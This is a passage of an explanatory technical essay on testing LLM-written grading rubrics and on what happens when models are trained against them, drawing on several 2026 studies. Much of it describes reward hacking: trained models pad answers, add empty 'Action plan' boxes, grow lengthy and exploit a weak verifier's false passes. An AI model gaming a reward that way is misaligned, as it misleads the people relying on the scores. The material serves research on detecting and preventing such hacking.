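A score computed with the hospital manager's own weights is a useful check only if it agrees with her judgment. *ARCANE* couldn't test this, because its "true utility" was itself a rubric score. A real test requires the manager to judge reports that weren't used to make the rubric.

### A test to run before using the rubric

1. Set aside some tasks, and don't use them to train the rubric writer, word the criteria or set the weights. Have the worker that will do the real job write several reports for each.
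2. Ask the manager to rank or score these reports without seeing the rubric or its scores. Show her a few again some weeks later, to find out how often she agrees with herself.
3. Score the same reports with the finished rubric.
4. Compare the rubric's agreement with her to chance, to the same language model judging without a rubric, and to her agreement with herself.
5. If the rubric falls short, replace its criteria, weights and verifier one at a time to find out which is at fault.

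The test should use reports from the real worker, because agreement depends heavily on which outputs are compared. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts rank research reports from six AI systems, then compared the experts' choices with an automatic score that combines a rubric with three other measures. The score agreed with the experts on 83.7% of pairs when the two systems differed greatly in quality, but on only 43.4% when comparing the two best systems.

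Those experts could declare a tie, so guessing at random among the three possible verdicts would be right a third of the time rather than half.

Comparing the rubric with a rubric-free judge matters because the judge may already do well, as the one in *CDRRM* did. Only the pairs on which the two methods disagree can show which is better. Suppose they disagree on 20 pairs out of 100, and the rubric is right on 14 of those. The rubric's accuracy is then eight points higher, but if the two methods were equally accurate, the rubric would still be right on 14 or more of the 20 about 6% of the time.

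### What each measure catches and misses

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the rubric puts in the manager's order. Spearman's rank correlation compares whole rankings of $n$ reports:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between a report's two ranks, and there are no ties. The correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and 0 on average for random ones. The loss from choosing the rubric's top report is

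$$L = \max_y U^*(y) - U^*(\hat{y}),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the report with the highest rubric score.

These measures can disagree sharply. Suppose the manager gives eight reports the utilities below, and two rubrics rank them:

| Report | Manager's utility | Rank under rubric 1 | Rank under rubric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.88 | 3 | 8 |
| C | 0.86 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 0.30 | 1 | 6 |
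| E | 0.28 | 5 | 5 |
| F | 0.26 | 6 | 4 |
| G | 0.24 | 7 | 3 |
| H | 0.22 | 8 | 2 |
| **Pairwise accuracy** | | 89% | 25% |
| **Rank correlation** | | 0.86 | −0.33 |
| **Loss from top choice** | | 0.60 | 0 |

Rubric 1 misorders only three of the 28 pairs, but all three involve report D, which it ranks first. D is polished but uses the wrong year's budget, and the rubric has no row that checks for this. Taking the top-ranked report gives the manager one worth 0.30 to her, whereas picking one at random would have given her 0.49 on average. Rubric 2 ranks the best report first, even though it misorders most pairs.

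If the hospital only wants to pick one report from each batch, the loss is the right measure. It should be averaged over many tasks, since rubric 2 may have been lucky here, and compared with the loss from a random pick, which is also small when all the reports are about equally good. But the loss ignores how the rubric orders the reports below first place. Rubric 2 would be a very poor training reward, because training uses the score of every report in the group. NDCG falls between these measures, but it needs the correction for chance described earlier.

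Neither accuracy nor correlation changes if a rubric adds 20 points to every report's score. This is harmless for choosing between reports, but not if the hospital sends out any report that scores above 80.

Textual similarity to a gold rubric is the easiest measure to compute, because it needs no reports and no new judgments. The usual method matches each criterion in one rubric to the most similar criterion in the other, repeats this in the other direction, and averages the similarity scores. This would reveal that a rubric lacks the budget comparison, but not that its weights are bad or its verifier is unreliable. It can also miss important differences in wording. "Compares spending with this year's budget" and "compares spending with last year's budget" differ by one word, but a report can pass one and fail the other.

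*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) used several methods to generate rubrics with Qwen3-14B for 300 HealthBench conversations. It compared their wording with that of the physicians' rubrics, then used both sets to score physician-written answers.

| Method | Word overlap | Similarity of meaning | Rank correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.231 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| Random example rubrics | 0.293 | 0.548 | 0.466 |
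| Fine-tuning on physicians' rubrics | 0.311 | 0.481 | 0.457 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.311 | 0.551 | 0.331 |
| Example rubrics from similar questions | 0.331 | 0.567 | 0.545 |

Reinforcement learning rewarded the model mainly for similarity to the physicians' rubrics. The trained model's rubrics were at least as similar to the physicians' as those written from random examples, but their scores had the lowest correlation of any method. The method RubricRAG is named for retrieves physicians' rubrics for similar questions and shows them to the model as examples. It produced the most similar rubrics and also had the highest correlation, so similarity still has some value.

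Its rubrics also contained more repetition. One gave points for advising that a patient be transferred and deducted points for not advising it, which counts the same thing twice. Matching each criterion to its closest counterpart doesn't penalise this, because both versions have a good match.

### Replacing one part at a time

Weights are the easiest part to replace, because the manager can set her own and the verifier's existing scores only need to be totaled again. To test the verifier, a person scores the same reports on the same criteria, with the weights unchanged. To test the criteria, the manager writes her own list, and the same verifier scores the reports on both lists. All criteria on both lists should have equal weight, so that a difference in weights isn't mistaken for a difference in criteria.

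If the rubric still disagrees with her after all three replacements, either a weighted sum can't express her preferences or her judgments are inconsistent. The reports she judged twice help tell these apart.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, ran part of this test on 100 pairs of answers. They swapped the source of the criteria and the judge separately, and measured how often the judge chose the answer that people preferred:

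| Judge | Human-written criteria | Gemini-written criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Better criteria raised accuracy by 29 to 31 points, and a better judge raised it by 7 to 9. With only 100 pairs, the smaller gain is uncertain, but the larger one is too large to be due to chance. Even people did badly when they had to follow Gemini's criteria.

### RubricBench and the difficulty of writing criteria

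The full benchmark, from March 2026, has 1,147 pairs of answers taken from existing preference datasets, covering chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if it was hard in at least one of three ways: the request had several requirements, some of them unstated; the worse answer looked better, for instance because it was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident; or the reasoning contained errors that didn't show in the final answer.

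Two annotators then wrote a list of yes/no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined the lists. Most of the final rubrics have four to six criteria.

Seven language models judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves and with the human one:

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
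| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

DeepSeek gained 19 points from its own rubrics, far more than the other six models, which gained 1.6 to 6.5. It also started well below the 50% expected from guessing, which can happen when the worse answers are chosen to look better. The further gain from human rubrics was much more consistent, at 22 to 28 points and about 26 on average.

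The models mostly failed to write down requirements that the request left unstated. With DeepSeek as the judge, human rubrics added 8 points on instruction following, where the request often states the requirements. They added 64 points on safety, where the right answer is often a refusal and the models' own rubrics rewarded compliance. In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that makes up a rate of 3%. The same could happen with a hospital report if the worker invented a missing figure and the rubric checked only that the totals added up.

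Sampling more rubrics did not improve GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, which was 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two randomly chosen human criteria, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric.

Comparing the generated criteria with human ones makes the generated rubrics look slightly worse than they are. Across five generation methods, 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations. But one method wrote about 15 criteria per request, so even if five of those covered all five criteria in a human rubric, two thirds would still count as hallucinations. The methods also missed 46% to 74% of the human criteria, which is a more serious problem.

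Judges can also misapply criteria. With the same human rubrics, GPT-4o-mini was about 12 points less accurate than Gemini-3-Flash. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that one answer lacked it, but chose that answer anyway because its explanation was better. In this setup, the judge reads the rubric and picks a winner, so it can let something minor outweigh an essential requirement. Scoring each criterion separately and adding up the weighted scores would prevent that mistake, but the judge could still get a single criterion wrong.

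The pairs were chosen to be misleading, so these percentages don't predict how often a rubric would fail on ordinary reports. The gap between generated and human criteria may be smaller when the better answer also looks better.

### Why other studies seem to disagree

Generated rubrics look barely better than guessing in *RubricBench*, but Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026) found in *PanCanBench* that such rubrics rank models in almost the same order as experts' rubrics do. Their benchmark has 282 real questions from patients with pancreatic cancer and their families. Two cancer specialists in training independently wrote rubrics for each question, AI models polished and merged them, and a third specialist made the final decisions. GPT-5 wrote a second set of rubrics from the same guidelines and sample answers.

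Scores for 22 models were 17.9 points higher on average under GPT-5's rubrics. Grok-4's score rose from 80.4% to 95.2%, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. Yet 18 of the 22 models moved by at most one place in the ranking. The same judge applied both sets of rubrics, so the higher scores must come from the criteria and their points.

Averaging over many questions explains much of the difference from *RubricBench*. Suppose one model is truly five points better than another, and the rubric's error in comparing them on a single question is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 points. The rubric scores the better model higher on only 57% of questions. If the errors are independent, the better model's average over 282 questions is higher more than 99% of the time. The hospital could use such a rubric to decide which worker to buy, but the manager couldn't rely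 on it to choose between two reports this quarter.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that are always in the same direction. The model o3 scored highest under the experts' rubrics, at 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than the other GPT-family models. The rubrics mostly checked whether an answer covered the right points, and even experts can't list every false statement an answer might contain.

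Hwang and colleagues report that experts preferred an automatic rubric to a human-written one, which looks even more favourable to automation. The automatic method merges the important points from several systems' reports. Five experts each judged reports on five questions, then compared three rubrics for the same questions. The automatic rubric won 70% of its comparisons, a rubric from a simpler language-model method won 40%, and the human-written one won 28%.

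But the experts judged the rubrics on coverage, comprehensiveness and ease of use, not on whether they ranked reports correctly. A method that pools points from many reports has an obvious advantage on the first two. In a related experiment on 60 pairs, the rubric's score agreed with experts' ratings of coverage 58.3% of the time (Kendall's tau of 0.49), but with their overall preferences only 25.0% of the time (tau of zero). On a larger set of 600 comparisons, agreement with overall preferences was still only 47.3%. The rubric measured coverage reasonably well, but coverage was a poor guide to which report the experts preferred.

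The most recent evidence comes from *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Handshake AI. Its method drafts five rubrics, keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's, then adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones. *Rubricon* compares each rubric's ranking of eight models' answers to the same task with an expert rubric's ranking. The average rank correlation was between 0.385 and 0.516 on four benchmarks, with an overall mean of 0.428. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.428 means the two rubrics put about 65% of pairs of answers in the same order.

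Rubric-writing models that did well on their own tests did worse here. The one that Lv and colleagues trained on experts' choices between research reports had correlations of 0.17 to 0.36, and the one from *OpenRubrics* had correlations of 0.07 to 0.28. The comparison with Rubricon isn't entirely fair, because these models received only the request, while Rubricon also received sample answers and, on two benchmarks, expert-written material.

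Rubricon's correlation of 0.388 on HealthBench isn't directly comparable to the 0.545 in *RubricRAG*. *RubricRAG* uses one answer per question and correlates the scores across questions. Two rubrics' scores can correlate across questions even if the rubrics rank answers to the same question differently. Of the two figures, only Rubricon's measures agreement about answers to the same question, which is what the manager needs.

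Tkachenko and colleagues also tested their method, Rubricon, on RubricBench and report an accuracy of 59.8%, the highest of the six methods they compared. This accuracy counts only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.10. For Rubricon, 51% of pairs met that threshold. For *OpenRubrics*, 62% did, and its accuracy was 57.5%. If a coin toss settled the remaining pairs, Rubricon would score 55.0% and *OpenRubrics* 54.7%. Leaving more pairs undecided can raise this kind of accuracy, so a fair test should report both the accuracy and the share of pairs decided.

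Agreement with an expert's rubric also doesn't guarantee agreement with the expert. In Dhole's study, physicians' own answers earned on average only 37% of the available points under physicians' rubrics. This may be partly because rubrics reward answers that cover a lot, while a physician may prefer to answer briefly. Zhao and colleagues similarly attribute the low scores of Claude models mainly to short answers. If the hospital manager wants two pages she can read before a meeting, a rubric could match an expert's almost perfectly and still favour a ten-page report she wouldn't finish.

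## What happens when a model is trained against the rubric

A rubric that passes the tests in the previous section ranks the worker's current reports well. Training against the rubric changes those reports, favouring whatever earns points, including points the verifier awards by mistake.

Suppose 2% of the worker's financial reports have a bold box headed "Action plan" that contains only generic advice. The language model that judges recommendations gives these reports full marks for them when they deserve half, so the box earns five extra points. In a test on current reports, only about 4% of pairs have the box in one report and not the other, so the mistake barely affects the rubric's measured accuracy. During training, reports with the box tend to score above their group's average, so GRPO makes the box more common. If each update raises the odds of a box by 10%, 50 updates take it from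 2% of reports to about 70%. By then the recommendations row barely rewards real recommendations, because the box earns full marks without them. Anything the rubric leaves out can also get worse, as the theorem on omitted attributes showed.

### The score keeps rising after the answers stop improving

Researchers first measured overoptimisation with direct reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that as optimisation against a learned reward model continues, the score from a separate "gold" reward model rises, peaks and then falls.

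Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern with rubrics. They trained the worker, Qwen3-8B, with GRPO on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 training steps, the worker answered questions from HealthBench-Hard, which weren't in the training data. Both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model not used in training, graded the answers.

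Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In a second run, on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Late in that run, every answer reached the length limit, and the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

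A judge that always scores answers 20 points too high would raise its own curve, but that couldn't make the other judge's curve fall. The stronger judge's errors could still depend on the style of the answers, so the decline alone doesn't prove that quality fell. The medical decline is also only about three points in a single run, while the science decline is much harder to dismiss.

Both judges applied the same criteria, so the gap between their scores comes from differences in how they verified whether the criteria were met. Neither score could show the effect of a requirement missing from the rubric.

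### Measuring the verifier's share of the problem

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 study by researchers at Scale AI, separates the two faults. It mainly trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using GRPO on medical or science questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model. Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics, but their grades were not used in training.

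The researchers compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and looked at the criteria that the worker had just learned to satisfy, according to the training verifier. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three reference judges reject:

$$\text{Exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{c \in P} w_c\, r_c}{\sum_{c \in P} w_c}$$

Here $P$ is the set of new passes, the criteria on any question that the training verifier passes at this checkpoint but failed at the one before. The weight of criterion $c$ is $w_c$, and $r_c$ is 1 if all three reference judges fail it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the hospital's verifier newly passes a report on recommendations (10 points), tone (10) and the top three categories (15), but all three reference judges fail it on recommendations. The exploitation rate is then 10/35, or about 29%.

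| Training verifier | Agreement with reference judges (medicine, science) | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, most of what the worker learned late in training had no value by the reference judges' standards. Larger workers had the same problem. For those with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

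Part of the rise could occur because few genuine new passes remain once a worker has made the easy real improvements, so false ones make up a larger share even if their number stays the same. But HealthBench scores provide separate evidence that the worker got worse. The medical worker trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still at 0.316.

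The remaining 15–21% with the strong verifier may overstate its errors, because the reference judges may be wrong where they disagree with it. When the researchers compared all the models with human experts' pass/fail labels, GPT-OSS-120B matched the medical experts about as well as the reference judges did, with an F1 of 80.2 against 79.7 to 80.9. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, only about four points lower on this static test, but the difference under training was very large.

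The researchers sorted 53,447 false passes into three kinds:

| Verifier error | Share | What it would look like in the hospital report |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for recommendations with costs, and the verifier passes recommendations without costs |
| Treating something implied as if the answer stated it | 34.6% | The criterion asks why revenue fell, and the verifier passes a table that only shows the fall |
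| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a comparison with last year's budget, and the verifier passes one with last year's spending |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. Splitting compound criteria should prevent many errors of the first kind. Instructions alone don't, since these errors occurred even though the grading prompt included an instruction to fail a criterion if any part was missing. Splitting also gives a topic more rows, so someone has to divide the original points among them.

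### When the verifier is right and the rubric is incomplete

The second half of the Scale AI study asks whether a better verifier is enough. The researchers took the medical worker trained with GPT-OSS-120B and compared its answers with those of the original model on 500 questions. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. The same three judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7, show where the trained model lost:

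| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. About 90% of their weight was on criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Under 9% was on criteria that check for errors or forbid something. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

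Longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims of every kind. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the "present" criteria contained more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. The number of false claims still matters to a patient, or to a hospital manager who has to find the one wrong figure in a much longer report.

The prompt for the judges without a rubric may have widened the gap. It told them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medicine, but it favours the original model's shorter answers. No doctors or patients compared the two models.

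### Points that make up for a missed essential

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, finds the same reversal and attributes much of it to adding up criteria. It measures the coverage and appropriateness of medical answers. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

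Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

To see why, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it added 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test didn't lower it at all. A paraphrase with the same meaning moved the reward by about one point, so the last two effects are no larger than noise. A worker can score well, then, by leaving out the difficult decision and mentioning more items. The hospital could check for this before any training by deleting the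 one recommendation the manager most needs and measuring how far the score falls.

The study then changed one part of the training at a time. All the trained models in this table are averages over three runs:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
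| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drifting from the original | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The protocol-level rubric described earlier, with its grouped criteria and failure clauses, recovers 10.8 points of appropriateness and improves coverage. Shorter answers and different weights recover almost nothing. The drift penalty works mostly by preventing the worker from learning.

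Joint conditions don't seem to be essential, though. Having the judge read the whole list and give one overall score worked just as well, and so did a version with partial credit for each group (36.3). The only feature these versions share is that no criterion earns points by itself. Since Lv and colleagues found that all-or-nothing gates did worse than a plain sum, partial credit looks like the safer choice. The failure clauses added 2.3 points, less than the variation between runs.

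Even the best of these rewards left the worker far below the untrained model on appropriateness, because the group scores are still added together and extra material still raises the total. Adding a criterion for staying on the question raised the protocol-level result to 43.1. Fine-tuning the same model on example answers, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score, gave an appropriateness of 66.3 and about the same coverage as the protocol-level rubric. Using a rubric to pick examples avoided the damage done here by training on its score, although the fine-tuned model did worse on a medical exam.

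The collapse also depends on the task. With the same criteria for all four subjects, training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. A language model did all the scoring, and it agreed with individual physicians slightly less than they agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65).

### Matching the remedy to the fault

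| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger verifier | False passes | Exploitation rate in medicine of 15–21% instead of 39–65% | A higher price for every judgment |
| Joint conditions and penalties | Easy points that make up for essential failures | 10.8 points more appropriateness | One rewrite of each rubric |
| Dropping criteria at random | Shortcuts that satisfy a single criterion | Late in training, 2 points more in medicine and 7 in science | No extra judging |
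| Repairing rubrics before training | Missing or vague criteria | 7 points more accuracy on preference pairs | Several rounds of model calls per rubric |
| Updating rubrics during training | Faults that appear as the worker changes | 3.2 and 4.4 points in *MetaRubric*, which also changed weights | Model calls throughout training |
| Early stopping | Damage that comes late | Gives up at most 0.13% of the reference score instead of up to 1.81% | Extra samples at each checkpoint |

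Once a hospital knows what is going wrong, it can use the table to see which remedies it should consider, but not which is best, because the effects are on different scales.

A stronger verifier is the obvious remedy for false passes. In the Scale AI study, it also reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, but didn't eliminate it. Stronger verifiers can be expensive. Yang, Guo and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.6 at about 20 times the cost of GPT-4o-mini, so they used it only for periodic checks. Code is cheaper still when it can do the checking, as it can for the hospital's revenue totals.

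**Dropping criteria at random.** Rubric Dropout removes a new random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step and scores every answer in a GRPO group on the ones that remain. Suppose each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, and one report beats its group's average by 20 points on a single criterion while another beats it by 5 points on each of four. Both reports lead by 10 points on average, but the first report's lead is either 0 or 20, with a standard deviation of 10, while the second's has a standard deviation of 5. The noisier signal should make the model slower to learn tricks that satisfy a single criterion. Rubric Dropout offers this explanation only as an intuition.

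Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Nearly all of these results come from single runs, and one of the smaller models gained nothing in medicine at that dropout rate. Dropout only slowed the decline. In science, the run without dropout peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it there would have given a much better model than training to the end with dropout.

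Dropout works less well when several rows of the rubric cover the same requirement. If three such rows each have a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Grouping rows with similar wording and dropping them as a block improved the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did slightly worse than leaving the rubric alone (27.0% against 28.2%). Dropout can't help with a requirement that was never in the rubric. The hospital would also want to exempt the revenue totals from dropout, because otherwise a wrong total would go unpenalized on some steps, but the study didn't test exemptions.

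**Repairing rubrics before training.** *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RubricArmor, that looks for gaps in a rubric before a worker can exploit them. A language model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task. The verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a judge that can't see the rubric confirms that the fault is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric until the bad answer loses points, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row bring no change.

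For the hospital, an attack might be a polished report that uses the wrong year's budget. Judging a few such reports herself would take the manager less time than thinking up every possible fault in advance. A language model is less likely to think of a fault that matters only to her.

Repairing the rubrics raised average accuracy on nine sets of preference pairs from 70.1% to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method. When the model only described possible faults instead of writing bad answers, accuracy was 71.7%. Workers trained with the repaired rubrics also performed best in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some margins were small. For example, Qwen3-4B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 42.4% with repaired rubrics and 41.7% with unrepaired ones.

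The study didn't track false passes or a stronger judge's score during training, so its evidence of less reward hacking is indirect. That evidence is mainly better results on HealthBench-Hard and after adjusting for length and style. More than half of the searches ended after three rounds in a row without an accepted change, and the cost levelled off after the third round. Many rubrics therefore probably never changed, either because they were sound or because the attacker wasn't good enough.

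**Updating rubrics during training.** A repaired rubric can still have faults that appear only in the trained worker's answers. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* adds criteria during training by comparing the worker's answers with reference answers. Another approach trains the rubric writer alongside the worker. Yang, Zhang and colleagues object that both approaches respond only to behaviour the worker has already shown. The figures for *MetaRubric* in the table are gains in benchmark scores, which don't show whether hacking fell. Updates also change the scale, so a score of 84 in March may not be comparable with an 84 in June, and the manager may no longer recognise the rubric she approved.

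**Stopping early.** To stop at the right time without paying for reference judges, the Scale AI researchers propose the self-internalization gap. They show the worker the rubric, sample ten answers to each of 300 questions, and measure how probable the worker finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big),$$

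where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If $\ell$ is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3, and a typical token is about 26% less probable without the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the worker writes more as it would if it could see the criteria. When the gap stops closing, it is time to stop training.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference judges' score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak verifier's score kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no reason to stop training earlier.

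But the reference score uses the same rubric, so this method detects only the first kind of fault. With the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end of training, yet judges without the rubric preferred the original model. Stopping early wouldn't have prevented the clinical model's decline either, since its appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps of a repeat run.

With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained medical worker scored 0.75 with the reference judges. Without the rubric in its prompt, it never scored above 0.38, even when trained with the weak verifier. If the manager already has a good rubric for this quarter's report, giving it to the worker is cheaper than training on it and may achieve more, though the worker could still neglect whatever the rubric omits.

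### Signs to watch for

The training score is a poor guide to whether the model is still improving. In the medical run by Yang, Guo and colleagues, it averaged 98% late in training, after a stronger judge's score had started to fall. Having the stronger judge grade a small, fixed set of held-out tasks every 20 or 25 steps shows whether the two scores are diverging, and takes far less compute than using that judge for training.

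Growing answer length is a warning sign that is easy to measure. Answers roughly quadrupled in length in the clinical study and nearly tripled in the strong-verifier medical run at Scale AI. A length limit removes this sign but not its cause, as the clinical study's shorter answers showed. Another sign is falling entropy, a measure of how varied a model's word choices are. In the science runs, the worker's entropy averaged 0.295 late in ordinary training and 0.347 with dropout.

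Someone has to judge the reports without the rubric to find what it leaves out. The hospital manager could read 20 pairs of reports, one from the original worker and one from the trained worker, without knowing which is which. If the two workers were equally good, she would prefer the original worker's report in 15 or more pairs only about 2% of the time. Training should stop after a result like that, regardless of the rubric score.

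## How learned rubrics compare with direct reward models

Direct reward models overoptimise too, so the failures in the previous section aren't enough reason to give up on rubrics. The hospital has to choose between imperfect proxies, and its options include two that fall between a rubric and a direct reward model:

| Scorer | What it returns | What the manager can read | How she can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
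| Direct reward model | One number | The number | Label new pairs and retrain |
| Reward model with fixed dimensions | A score on each dimension and a total | Scores for qualities such as helpfulness | Reweight the existing dimensions |
| Critique-writing reward model | A critique, then a score or a choice | The critique | Give new instructions, with uncertain effect |
| Learned rubric | A score on each criterion and a total | Criteria, weights and scores | Change weights or criteria for this task |

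ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, scores every output on the same list of named qualities, and a small network sets their weights for each request. Compositional preference models, from 2023, use a general language model to rate an output on a fixed list of features, then fit the weights to people's preferences. Both give the manager more than a single number, but neither scores whether revenue totals match the hospital's accounts.

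Critique-writing models, such as RM-R1, RRM and JudgeLRM, produce written reasoning before a verdict. That reasoning can mention the revenue totals, but the models select their criteria anew for each verdict.

### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with several kinds of feedback. The model wrote two answers to each request. A scorer picked the better one, and DPO made that answer more probable.

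For the checklist version, a model with 72 billion parameters wrote weighted yes/no questions for each request. It then scored each answer on every question 25 times, and the researchers averaged the results. Where possible, code also checked the answers. The rival scorers were ArmoRM, Skywork (a direct reward model with 27 billion parameters), and the same 72-billion-parameter model rating each answer as a whole.

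| Source of feedback | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original worker) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The checklist did best on the first three benchmarks, which test whether answers follow detailed instructions. Skywork did best on the last two, which test general conversation with corrections for style or length, so the claim in the study's title holds for only some tasks.

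The two scorers in the Skywork comparison also differ in size and training, and Skywork learned from preference data that the checklist method never used. The last two rows are a better test of the checklist itself because they use the same judge, and there the checklist adds 3.4 to 8.0 points. Some of that gain comes from the code checks, since the checklist version scored 73.8 on FollowBench without them. The checklist version also used more computation, because it sampled 25 scores for every question instead of 25 for the whole answer.

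The reward models usually predicted preferences better. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a set of labelled pairs, Skywork picked the preferred answer 98.1% of the time and the checklist 88.5%. On the safety part, the figures were 93.0% and 71.4%. But training with the more accurate scorer didn't always produce the better model. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* reports the same problem among rubric systems. Training with the most accurate of the pairwise rubric judges tested produced a model whose responses claimed to have followed the instructions, but it did worse on IFEval than before training.

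### Errors among the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that mistakes among the best outputs do the most damage in training. Suppose the true quality of the worker's original outputs is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the proxy's scores are too. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the probability of an output that the proxy scores $u$ by

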